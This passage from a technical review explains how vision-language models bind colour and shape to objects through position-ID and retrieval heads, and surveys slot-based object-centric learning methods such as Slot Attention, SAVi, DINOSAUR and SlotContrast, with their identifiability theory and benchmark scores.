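They traced these steps to two groups of attention heads. Suppose the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption mentions the red square, so the model should continue with "blue". They ran the model on a second image with the objects swapped, then copied the outputs of individual heads from that run into the first. Some heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, shifted the answer towards "red". These position ID heads had supplied the circle's location in the second image, "left", which is where the red square is in the first.

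Another test kept the locations the same but changed an object's colour, for example by replacing the blue circle in the second image with a green one. Heads in layers 21 to 27 now shifted the answer towards "green" because they carry the colour itself. These feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the image patches of the object the model was about to describe.

If retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, changing the ID should make them retrieve the wrong object. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys of patches at two locations, and used it to swap the position IDs of two objects while leaving the image unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt used the same arithmetic on people and countries. Swapping the IDs in the retrieval layers made the model report the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. Swapping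 them in earlier layers was far less effective.

### Where the model gets the order

Position IDs could come from the vision encoder, or the language model could compute them itself. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated which is the case in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. Their simplest images contained three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model had to name the colour of the square next to a given square.

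They first confirmed that Qwen2-VL-7B uses order. Suppose that in one image the correct answer is red, the colour of the leftmost square, and the rightmost square is blue. In a second image, the correct answer is black, the colour of the rightmost square. They copied the vector at the last word from the second image's run into the first's, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 19, the answer stayed red. In layers 20 to 22 it became blue, which means they had transferred "rightmost" and the model had looked up the colour in the first image. In layers 23 to 27 it became black, because the vector already contained that colour. These stages closely match the two groups of heads that Assouel and colleagues found in the same model.

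To find the source of the order information, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens as they entered the language model. The probes identified almost perfectly which of the three positions an object occupied. When the researchers applied the same probes to the empty background, they found position information there too, in strips running across the image in line with each object. For example, the background next to the leftmost square also encoded "leftmost".

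They then tested whether the model uses these strips. They swapped the left and right squares in a second image and put tokens from it into the first, so that each square kept its colour but had the order signal of the opposite side. Replacing only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. Replacing those on the background strips as well made the model choose the opposite square, and this worked from the image tokens up to about layer 24 of the language model.

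The language model can also compute order itself. To show this, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that had appeared alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They then repeated the exchange of order signals in these altered images. This time, replacing the tokens on the squares was enough, as long as they did so in the middle layers (11 to 20).

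| Tokens replaced | Layers | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last word | 0–19 | None |
| Last word | 20–22 | Colour at the transferred position |
| Last word | 23–27 | Colour from the second image |
| Squares only | Any | No reliable change |
| Squares and background strips | Up to about 24 | Switches to the opposite square |
| Squares only, after removing the encoder's order signal | 11–20 | Switches to the opposite square |

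Order information therefore comes from both the encoder and the language model. The encoder's signal is dominant and spreads across the background, while the language model adds a weaker signal on the objects themselves, which acts as a backup. Five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families gave similar results, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one model.

This result is in some tension with the earlier study, in which changing the keys on the objects alone was enough to redirect the model. The difference in tasks may explain this, since Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape and Cui and colleagues asked about the neighbour of a square. The difference in interventions may also explain it, since a direct edit to the keys in the retrieval layers leaves the surrounding tokens less opportunity to counteract it. Neither explanation has direct experimental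 support.

### Strengthening the signal in photographs

If the encoder supplies most of the order information, strengthening its signal should correct some errors. Cui and colleagues tested this by asking a model whether one object in a COCO photograph was left or right of another, or above or below it. They added the directions found by their position probes to every image token, without having to tell the model where the objects were or which relation the question concerned.

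| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after strengthening | Errors corrected | Errors corrected by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 72% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 82% | 54.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of up to 55% is somewhat inflated, because the strength of the change was chosen separately for each question. The gains reportedly persisted when the strength was chosen on one set of images and tested on another. Scores fell by at most five points on seven benchmarks that do not test spatial relations.

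Probes trained on left and right corrected 33% of errors about above and below, nearly as many as probes trained on the vertical relation itself (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared code for order. Alternatively, the change could make the layout of the image more prominent in general, without supplying a specific order. In either case, the encoder had preserved information that the language model was not using.

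### When binding fails

These mechanisms do not always work. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave a search task from psychology to four of the leading systems of the time: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the models had to find a green circle among red ones, they were always right, even with 50 distractors. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires binding colour to shape, because neither feature alone identifies the target. On this task, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

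The models also made more errors when describing scenes whose objects shared features. For instance, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can report a yellow X. People make similar mistakes when they don't have time to attend to each object. Campbell and colleagues argue that such errors are a side effect of representing colours and shapes separately and reusing them across objects. A network with a dedicated unit for every combination would not make these errors, but it would need more resources and generalize less well, as Greff and colleagues described.

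Assouel and colleagues connected these errors to position IDs, which were weaker when objects shared features. In a four-by-four grid, Qwen2-VL-7B described the missing object correctly in 79% of scenes with distinctive objects and 59% of scenes with shared features. The researchers then replaced the position ID in the harder scenes with an average taken from the easier ones, which in effect gave the model the correct location of the missing object. Accuracy rose to 70%. Even so, this closed only about half the gap, which suggests that weak position IDs are one cause of the errors and that another step also fails, perhaps when the model retrieves the features.

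More recent open models still have this problem. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a similar search task. The model attended mainly to distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target. They then trained one version of the model to answer immediately and another to list the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering.

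The version that pointed to each object and the version that answered immediately both became nearly perfect at finding a single target. Only the pointing version could handle scenes with several targets, even though more targets should make the search easier. For counting, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained both versions on up to ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The pointing version generalized well to these larger numbers, while the version that answered immediately fell to 0%. The researchers conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. That holds better for their synthetic images than for photographs, where both versions had trouble counting even within the range they had trained on.

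Pointing also changes what happens inside a model. In Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, attention settled on one object at a time as the model wrote that object's coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for an early object with that for a later one made the model continue from the later object and skip those in between. The reverse replacement did not make it start again from the early object, so it was evidently keeping some record of how far it had got.

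The newer models make few errors on simple scenes. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2-VL-7B and its successor Qwen3-VL-8B both answered at least 99% of the questions about the three squares correctly. On photographs of three real objects, the older model scored 73%, the newer one 88%, and Pixtral-12B 44%. All the models in these two 2026 studies are open and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger commercial systems of 2026, and the scores from 2024 are even weaker evidence.

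### Whether an index amounts to an object

Whether these models represent objects depends partly on how object representation is defined. Huang and colleagues use a definition of binding information that allows any code that preserves which features go together, including slots, and treats location as a feature that can distinguish otherwise identical objects. Image tokens with position IDs can qualify under this definition. They also meet two of Greff and colleagues' requirements, because position IDs keep objects apart whatever they look like and work the same way for all of them.

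A slot holds a description of an object, whereas a position ID indicates where to find the object. The object's colour and shape stay in the image tokens until a retrieval head fetches them. Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs to the visual indexes that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed for human vision, which pick out objects without describing them. A model that can fetch any property when required may not need a complete description of the object in one place.

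A pointer still needs a target, and a strip of background tokens does not mark where an object begins and ends. The IsSameObject signal could supply those boundaries because it groups patches, though it does not give the group a label that the language model can look up. The pointer and the signal would therefore complement each other well, but these experiments do not establish that a model combines them.

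A more serious difficulty is that a position ID belongs to a place, not to the object there. Assouel and colleagues used this to identify the position ID heads. When the blue circle moved to the left, it took the index that the red square had had. This causes no trouble in a still image, but in the game of cups and balls, each cup would get a new index every time it moved, and two cups that swapped places would swap indices. To follow the cup with the ball, a model would also need to carry an object's identity from one frame to the next, and experiments on still images and fixed texts cannot show whether a model can do this.

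## The case for building object slots into the architecture

Advocates of slots want a vector that, unlike a position ID, stays with an object as it moves. Most slot-based models produce such vectors with Slot Attention, an algorithm that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*.

### How slots compete for an image

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors x₁, …, x_N, each containing information about one region and its position. Patch tokens would serve equally well. The model then creates K slots, s₁, …, s_K, by drawing random values from a single distribution whose mean and spread it has learned. It repeats the following four steps, usually three times:

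1. Score every patch against every slot: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ)/√D.
2. Divide each patch among the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over the slots.
3. Average the patches for each slot, weighted by its shares: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ.
4. Update each slot with a small recurrent network that combines the old slot with the new average: sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ).

As in a transformer, k, q and v are learned linear maps, and D is the length of the vectors they produce. Slot Attention differs from ordinary attention in the second step, which makes each patch's shares add up to one across the slots. A slot can therefore only gain a larger share of a patch if another slot loses some of it, and no patch goes unused. Ordinary attention would make each slot's weights add up to one across the patches, so two slots could both put all their weight on the red cube and none on the ball. When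 Locatello and colleagues switched to ordinary normalization, performance fell significantly on both of their tasks.

A small example shows how the slots compete. Suppose an image has two patches from a red cube, both with the vector (2, 0), and one from a blue ball, with the vector (0, 2). Slot A starts at (1, 0.5) and slot B at (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits the learned maps and the division by √D, and each slot becomes its new average.

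| Patch | Score with A | Score with B | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Red, (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Blue, (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Slot A's share of each red patch is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73. Its shares add up to 1.73, of which 1.46, or 84%, comes from the red patches, so its new value is 0.84 × (2, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 2), or about (1.69, 0.31). Slot B's shares add up to 1.27, of which 42% is red, so it moves to about (0.85, 1.15). Slot A is now much redder. Slot B now contains some red but is still more blue than red, and the two slots are further apart than when they started. A's share of each red patch and B's share of the blue patch both rise to 84% in the second round and 93% in the third.

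If both slots had started with the same values, each would have received half of every patch, and they would have stayed identical through every later round. The random starting values break this symmetry, which Greff and colleagues warned about.

The simplified procedure is close to soft k-means, a standard clustering method. Locatello and colleagues tested a similar simplification on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids. They measured how well its division of the image matched the true objects, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match. The simplified version scored 75.5%, and the full algorithm scored 98.8%.

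To train the model without labels, a decoder turns each slot separately into an image x̂ₖ and a mask. At every pixel, a softmax across the slots makes the masks mₖ add up to one, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σₖ mₖ ⊙ x̂ₖ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and the original image. In the middle of the red cube, one slot's mask should approach 1, so that the pixel takes its colour from that slot alone.

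### Carrying slots through a video

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed et al., 2021) introduced SAVi, a model designed to keep each object in the same slot from frame to frame. It alternates between two steps. A corrector applies Slot Attention to the current frame, starting from the slots it receives instead of random ones. A predictor, a small transformer in which the slots exchange information, then estimates the next frame's slots and passes them to the corrector.

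On simple synthetic videos, SAVi scored 92.8% for how well its slots matched the true objects, while Slot Attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3%. The score treats an object's appearances throughout a video as one group, so a model loses points whenever an object changes slots.

SAVi had much more trouble with scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds. When trained to reconstruct the frames, its slots came to represent fixed regions, often rectangles or stripes, instead of following objects. Kipf and colleagues then trained the model to predict optical flow, the apparent motion at each pixel, and gave it hints about where the objects were in the first frame. With just a point at the centre of each object as a hint, SAVi scored 78.3%, though it could still confuse two objects under heavy occlusion. A successor, *SAVi++* (2022), used sparse depth measurements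 as a training target.

SAVi's predictor uses only the slots from the current frame, a limitation that *Reasoning-Enhanced Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2024) later criticized. Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022) had already proposed an alternative in *SlotFormer*, a dynamics model that takes slots from several frames:

Ŝₜ₊₁ = Transformer(S₁, …, Sₜ).

Each S is the full set of slots for one frame. The model adds the predicted set to its input, drops the oldest set and repeats this to predict as far ahead as needed. It labels each slot with its time step but does not order the slots within a frame. A shortcut connection passes each slot directly to its successor, so the transformer only has to predict the change, and the same slot keeps representing the cube.

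Small errors would build up if the model were trained only on slots from real frames, so Wu and colleagues trained it on its own predictions, penalizing errors in both the slots and the images decoded from them. In their tests, the predicted frames looked more like the real ones than those of a similar transformer that used patch tokens, though such comparisons do not show whether slots are better for the same amount of compute.

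*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a successor called SlotSSM, which replaced the transformer with a state-space model, another kind of sequence network. SAVi is still used. *PlaySlot* (2025) builds a controllable video predictor on it, and *Causal-JEPA* (2026) calls it a standard object-centric encoder and trains it with seven slots.

### What advocates expect from slots

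The algorithm uses the same weights for every slot, and swapping the starting values of two slots only swaps their final values. So what the network learns about describing a cube in one slot applies to every slot. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files, the temporary records of individual objects that psychologists have proposed to explain human perception. For comparison, they trained a network that wrote its slots in a fixed order, with separate weights for each, and it scored only 60.4% on CLEVR6.

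A common format should also make new combinations easier to handle. A hundred kinds of object can form 4,950 different pairs, but a model that represents each object separately has only a hundred kinds to learn. If it was trained on some images with a red square and others with a blue triangle, it should be able to represent an image containing both.

Kipf and colleagues argue that objects divide a scene into parts that move nearly independently and interact only occasionally. When the ball hits the cube, the model has to update the slots for those two objects but can leave the table's slot unchanged. Wu and colleagues also expect predictions to be more consistent when each slot contains a whole object than when each patch token contains only a piece of one.

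*Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) also gives a mathematical argument for slots. It considers a model that learns objects' properties by comparing images before and after small changes to those properties. It proves that, under its assumptions, an encoder that processes each object separately needs only as many changes per image as one object has properties. The number of objects doesn't matter because the problem reduces to that of a single object. However, the proof assumes that the image has already been divided correctly into objects, so it doesn't show that a model with slots will learn to divide images correctly.

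In the single-author preprint *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) expects a state divided into objects to support new combinations, clearer causal pathways and more structured search, and to be easier to intervene on than one undivided vector. Ease of intervention also matters for audits. But Kim warns that a model trained only to predict what it observes can learn correlations without learning what a different action would cause. Watching a hand push a cup a thousand times does not establish what the cup would do if the hand stopped, even if the cup has its own slot.

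### What the architecture guarantees

All these arguments depend on each slot containing one real object. Slot Attention guarantees only that every patch is divided among a fixed number of vectors in a common format. In the three-patch example, slot A never becomes purely red, because a softmax never assigns a share of exactly zero.

Locatello and colleagues say that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se". It could just as well group patches by colour or by region, and the training task determines which grouping it learns. Objects are often a good choice for reconstruction, because one vector can describe a region compactly if its parts share a position, colour and shape. But on a dataset of simple block shapes, one of five training runs divided the images into stripes instead. The researchers left that run out of the reported average and found that such failures were easy to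 recognize from the high reconstruction error.

In most runs, the model spread the background over all the slots. Of five training runs of an 11-slot version on CLEVR6, only one gave the background a slot of its own. These runs differed only in their random starting point, so the architecture alone cannot have determined what each slot would represent. The scores exclude the background, so the difference did not affect them.

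### When slots provably match objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, investigated what else has to hold for each slot to capture one object. They imagine that an unknown process f draws an image from the true properties of K objects:

x = f(z₁, …, z_K).

Each zₖ is a list of M numbers, such as an object's position, size and colour. A model identifies the objects if each of its slots contains all the information in exactly one zₖ and nothing about the others. The model may encode that information in its own way and list the objects in any order.

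The theorem makes two main assumptions about the process. One is compositionality, which means that each pixel depends on at most one object. Moving the ball slightly must not alter a pixel that shows the cube. The other is irreducibility, which means that no object divides into two parts with nothing in common. To state this precisely, they use the Jacobian J, a table of how much each pixel changes when each property changes. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂,

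rank J(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂).

The rank counts the independent ways the pixels can vary. If a cube has three properties and each half depends on all three, each half has rank 3, and so does the whole cube. Since 3 is less than 6, the sum of the halves' ranks, this division passes the test. Two unrelated shapes described by a single list of properties would fail it.

Under these assumptions, according to the theorem, a model identifies the objects if it meets three conditions. It must be invertible, which means it reconstructs every image perfectly. Its decoder must be compositional, and it must have exactly as many numbers available to represent the scene as the scene has properties.

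The proof depends on that lack of spare capacity. Suppose a cube and a ball have three properties each, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. If it puts the left half of the cube in one slot and the right half in the other, each slot needs all three of the cube's properties. This uses all six numbers and leaves none for the ball, so the model cannot reconstruct the image. Splitting an irreducible object always takes extra capacity, so a model with none to spare cannot split one and still reconstruct the whole image.

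The theorem requires every combination of properties to be possible, however rare, but it does not require objects to be statistically independent. A coffee cup in a scene makes a table more likely, yet the two are separate objects. A method that used statistical independence to separate objects could wrongly merge them.

Brady and colleagues measure how far a decoder departs from compositionality by multiplying each pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another, then summing the products over all pixels and pairs of slots. The sum is zero only if each pixel depends on at most one slot. They trained 180 small models on artificial data that met the assumptions. The models with both a low sum and a low reconstruction error identified the objects well, as predicted.

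Slot Attention and two other models followed the same general trend on images of two to four simple shapes, although they violated the capacity assumption. Each model had four slots of 16 numbers, and a slot needed far fewer to encode a shape's five properties. The slots also contained some information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. Clean masks are therefore weak evidence that a slot contains only one object, because masks show only what the decoder draws, and the slot may store more.

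Brady and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes break their assumptions. Reflections, translucent materials, and edges where one object hides another make a pixel depend on two objects. Slots without a fixed order also cause a technical problem. Swapping two of them produces the same image, so the mapping from slots to image can't be uniquely inverted. The theorem explains how slots can come to match objects in simple scenes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will in real scenes such as a kitchen.

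### New combinations of familiar objects

The theorem also does not cover combinations that were missing from training, where advocates expect slots to help most. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. They assume that training shows every possible state of each object but only some combinations of those states. For instance, a square and a triangle might each appear at every height, but always at nearly the same height as each other. The model then has to handle a high square with a low triangle.

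They prove that this works if the model meets two further conditions. Its decoder has to be additive, which means that it draws each slot separately and adds up the images:

f̂(z) = φ₁(z₁) + … + φ_K(z_K).

The square's slot then produces the same picture whatever the triangle's slot contains, so the decoder can draw the new combination correctly. The encoder must also map the new image back to the right slots, but ordinary training includes no such images. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore mix slots from two training images, decode the mixture z′ into a new image, encode that image, and penalize any difference between the encoder's output and z′.

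Standard Slot Attention meets neither condition. Its softmax makes each mask depend on all the slots, so the decoder is not additive. Wiedemer and colleagues changed one feature of the model at a time and tested each version on images of two shapes that never overlapped. A perfect score in the table is 1. Every version scored 0.99 on both measures for familiar combinations.

| Version of Slot Attention | Identifying objects in new combinations | Reconstructing new combinations |
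|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With practice on mixed slots as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

An additive decoder alone barely helped the full model, because the encoder still failed on the new images. The researchers take these results as evidence that generalization to new combinations will not emerge naturally in models like Slot Attention. This weakens the simplest argument for reuse, since separate vectors in a common format were not enough to produce that generalization even for two shapes on a black background.

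The remedy has drawbacks. Softmax masks break additivity, but they help a decoder show one object in front of another, and an additive decoder allows no such interaction between slots. In richer data, mixing slots at random could also produce absurd scenes, such as one with two backgrounds. Wiedemer and colleagues say their results do not yet provide a method for real-world scenes.

### How many objects, and which ones

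Someone has to choose the number of slots. If a scene has more objects than slots, some objects must share a slot or go missing. Having too many slots seems to do less harm. Locatello and colleagues normally used seven slots for scenes with up to six objects, and any slot without an object captured only background. Training with 11 slots made the model slightly worse at finding objects, though more slots may have helped it predict the objects' properties. They recommend setting the number of slots to a rough upper limit on the number of objects.

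The number of slots can also change after training, since all slots start from the same distribution. A model trained on scenes with at most six objects still separated objects well in scenes with up to ten when it had 11 slots. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) likewise treats the number of slots as a maximum and uses separate variables to mark which slots correspond to real objects. Setting a rough maximum is easy for a table with a few geometric solids on it but much harder for a busy street.

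Objects with parts raise a different difficulty, because the correct count depends on what the task treats as one object. SAVi partly addresses this by using boxes as hints about what to track. In one of Kipf and colleagues' videos, the dataset labels a pair of green toy fists as a single object. The model followed the fists in one slot when given one box around both, and in two slots when given a box around each. It did this even though it had been trained only with hints for whole objects, but Kipf and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal. A person or another system also has to supply the boxes.

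Irreducibility gives a more formal answer, but it is still ambiguous. A stack of chairs can count as one object if the chairs always move together, since they then share a position, but the chairs are separate objects if each can move by itself. The answer depends on which changes the imagined process allows, which again depends on the task. Brady and colleagues note that there is no universally agreed definition of an object, and they leave hierarchies of parts and wholes to future work. Under their theorem, a chair and its legs cannot have separate slots, because the same pixels would then depend on two slots.

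Water and smoke fit even less well. Water from one glass can fill two others and then flow back together, so there is no stable number of things for the slots to track. Smoke is translucent, so a pixel can depend on both the smoke and the wall behind it, which violates compositionality. Kipf and colleagues tested SAVi's segmentation only on videos of rigid objects with simple physics, so good results there are little evidence of how well it would segment fluids. Kim counts particles as another way to give a world state structure. They suit water better, because a stream can divide without any particle dividing. But a model that uses thousands of particles for the water loses the short list of objects that makes slots convenient, and it still needs a way to represent the glass as a whole.

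## Adding slots or masks to pretrained vision models

Slot Attention separates objects well in simple computer-generated scenes but fails on ordinary photographs. Pretrained vision transformers work on photographs but have no slots. To get the benefits of both, some research groups put slots on top of pretrained features, some replace slots with masks from a segmentation model, and some try to strengthen binding inside the network itself.

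### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, made slots work on photographs mainly by changing what the slots have to reconstruct. Their model, DINOSAUR, runs the image through a frozen DINO transformer to get a feature vector for each patch. It then trains the slots to reproduce those features, h, instead of the pixels:

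loss = ‖y − h‖².

In the simpler version of the model, the decoder combines the slots' predictions into y with masks, as Slot Attention's decoder does for pixels.

In an image of a person in a white shirt and dark trousers in front of a white wall, a slot that covers the shirt and the wall can reconstruct both with one colour, while a slot that covers the person needs two colours and the boundary between them. Grouping by colour reduces the pixel error quickly, so training on pixels does little to make a slot cover the whole person. DINO's features vary less within an object than pixel colours do, which makes the shirt and trousers easier to reconstruct together.

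Seitzer and colleagues found that the reconstruction target mattered more than the encoder. When they gave Slot Attention a pretrained DINO encoder but kept pixels as the target, the masks came out as stripes, whether they froze the encoder or trained it further. When they used DINO features as the target, a convolutional encoder trained from scratch did about as well as the pretrained transformer.

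DINOSAUR accepts the claim by advocates of emergence that a network without slots has already learned most of what distinguishes objects in photographs. It still assumes, as advocates of slots do, that something has to compress this information into one vector per object.

### Two scores for slot quality

Researchers usually judge slot models by comparing their masks with the true objects. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), which also lies behind the scores for Slot Attention and SAVi in the previous section, considers every pair of pixels that lie on objects:

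FG-ARI = (S − E) / (½(P + T) − E), where E = P·T/N.

N is the number of pairs, P the number that share a slot, T the number that share a true object, and S the number that share both. E is the value of S expected by chance, so a random division scores about 0.

Mean best overlap (mBO) finds the mask that best fits each true object. The fit is the area the mask and object share divided by the area they cover together, and mBO is the average fit over objects.

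Suppose a cube and a ball cover four pixels each:

| What the slots cover | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| One slot per object, each with four background pixels as well | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The cube split between two slots, the ball in a third | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both objects in one slot | 0.00 | 0.50 |

FG-ARI does not penalize the spill into the background in the first row, and mBO scores that spill the same as a complete failure to separate the objects.

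If the cube and the ball swap slots between two frames of a video, each frame has a perfect FG-ARI of 1 by itself, but the score for both frames together is −0.07. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100, as in the figures below.

FG-ARI and mBO can rank models in opposite orders. Seitzer and colleagues compared a decoder that draws each slot separately with a transformer decoder that draws all of them jointly. On MOVi-C, a set of synthetic scenes with scanned household objects, the separate decoder scored higher on FG-ARI (66.0 against 55.7) but lower on mBO (35.0 against 42.4). The joint decoder produced tighter masks but used spare slots to split objects.

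They also tried features from other pretrained models as targets. On COCO photographs, MAE features gave an FG-ARI of 37.7, close to the 40.9 for DINO features. Li and colleagues' probe had found very little IsSameObject signal in MAE on photographs, so features can do poorly on that probe and still be useful for forming slots.

### Keeping a slot on the same object

A slot model for video can carry its slots from frame to frame, as SAVi does, but reconstructing the current frame does not require it to notice what moves together. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, added a target that does. Their model, VideoSAUR, compares each patch i in one frame with every patch j in a later one, normally the next. It converts the cosine similarities Aᵢⱼ into probabilities:

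Pᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₙ exp(Aᵢₙ/τ),

setting the probability to zero wherever the similarity is negative. The constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. From the slots for the present frame, the decoder has to predict these probabilities, which roughly indicate where similar patches will be. If a cube slides to the right, all its patches shift together, so it is efficient to describe them in one slot.

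On MOVi-C, this target raised FG-ARI to 60.8, from 40.2 with feature reconstruction. On six-frame clips from YouTube, it scored lower than feature reconstruction when used alone (26.2 against 35.4), but combining the two raised the score to 39.5. SAVi, an earlier model, scored 11.1 on these clips, lower than the 24 obtained by dividing the frame into fixed blocks without using the image content.

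VideoSAUR's slots could still move to another object or to the background in longer videos with occlusions. In *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024) addressed this with SlotContrast, which they presented at a conference in 2025. It adds a loss that compares slots directly:

lossᵢ = −log [exp(sim(sᵢ,ₜ₋₁, sᵢ,ₜ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(sᵢ,ₜ₋₁, s′)/τ)].

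The numerator compares slot i with itself one frame later, and s′ in the denominator runs over the other slots in the training batch. The loss falls when a slot stays similar to itself in the next frame and differs from those other slots.

A slot could satisfy the new loss by storing only its own number and ignoring the video. Slot 3 would then look the same in every frame and differ from slot 4. Manasyan and colleagues made this harder by including slots from other videos in the comparison. Every video starts from the same set of learned slots, so if slot 3 contained only its number, it would be identical across videos, which the loss penalizes. On MOVi-C, FG-ARI was 49.7 without the new loss, 54.8 when the loss compared slots only within a video, and 69.3 when the loss compared them across the batch.

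On full YouTube videos of up to 76 frames, SlotContrast scored higher than a version of VideoSAUR with newer DINOv2 features, with an FG-ARI of 38.0 against 31.2 and an mBO of 33.7 against 29.7. On synthetic videos, its masks fit objects less closely than VideoSAUR's, with an mBO of 32.7 against 38.9 on MOVi-C. Learning the starting slots improved FG-ARI, but the number of slots could no longer be changed after training, as it could in the original algorithm.

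### Where slots go wrong on real images

DINOSAUR sometimes put related objects, such as several animals of the same kind, into one slot. This happened more with the joint decoder, so the pretrained features are not the only cause. The number of slots also affected whether an object stayed whole or was split into parts.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues found that feature reconstruction alone tended to fragment large objects and backgrounds. Manasyan and colleagues point out that when a video model uses every slot, even unneeded ones, a slot can switch from one object to a part of another. SlotContrast left more of its spare slots inactive, though it typically used two or three for the background. Its masks also sometimes extended past an object into the surrounding background.

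*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) adds slots to a pretrained image generator, with a separate token for background and style. The slots guide a generator that already produces realistic images, so researchers can remove or replace an object by editing its slot.

Small objects are a particular problem for robots. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) trained slots on DINOv2 features for tasks such as rearranging three cubes, but the slots often merged the cubes with the robot or the background. A cube that covers six of 1,369 patches makes up less than half a percent of the patches in the reconstruction loss, so a model can do well on that loss while representing the cube badly.

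Goswami and colleagues chose slots partly because predictors that work on patch tokens also tend to neglect small objects. Their experience suggests that slots do not fix this weakness unless training emphasizes small objects. To add that emphasis, they used SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, to produce masks of the robot, the background and each object. They reduced the masks to the patch grid, assigning a patch to an object if the object covered more than 15% of it, and trained the slots to match these masks as well as the features. The resulting model still uses slots, but it no longer learns to discover objects from unlabeled images alone.

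### Separating objects with a segmentation model

If a segmentation model can be used to train slots to find objects, it may be simpler to use its masks directly. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects and that researchers should spend less effort on getting slots to do it.

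They compared slot models with two segmentation models on MOVi-C and on MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23 objects. Neither segmentation model had been trained on these datasets.

| Model | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, a fine-tuned successor | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES, a segmentation model | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
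| SAM, a segmentation model | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The largest gains are in how closely the masks fit the objects. The comparison is uneven, because the segmentation models were trained on images with masks and the slot models were not. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to insist on learning without labels when labeled data exist. They add that infants, whose perception often inspires this research, also have motion and depth cues.

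To test whether separation is useful, they built OCCAM, which uses masks to classify images without further training. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model or a slot model produces a mask for each object.
2. OCCAM turns everything outside the mask grey, crops the image to the object and enlarges it to the original size.
3. An image encoder such as CLIP processes each of these pictures separately.
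4. OCCAM chooses the picture most likely to show the main object and classifies it.

The test images have misleading backgrounds, such as a waterbird photographed on land. A classifier that relies on the background will get these wrong, but one that is given only the bird should not.

The last step, choosing the mask, is the hard one, and Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of doing it. The first picks the masked picture for which the classifier gives the correct label the highest probability. This is impossible in real use, but it shows what the masks would allow if the choice were nearly perfect. The second needs no label and relies on how certain a group of five CLIP models is about each picture.

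| Test (accuracy, %) | CLIP without masks | HQES masks, chosen without the label | HQES masks, chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
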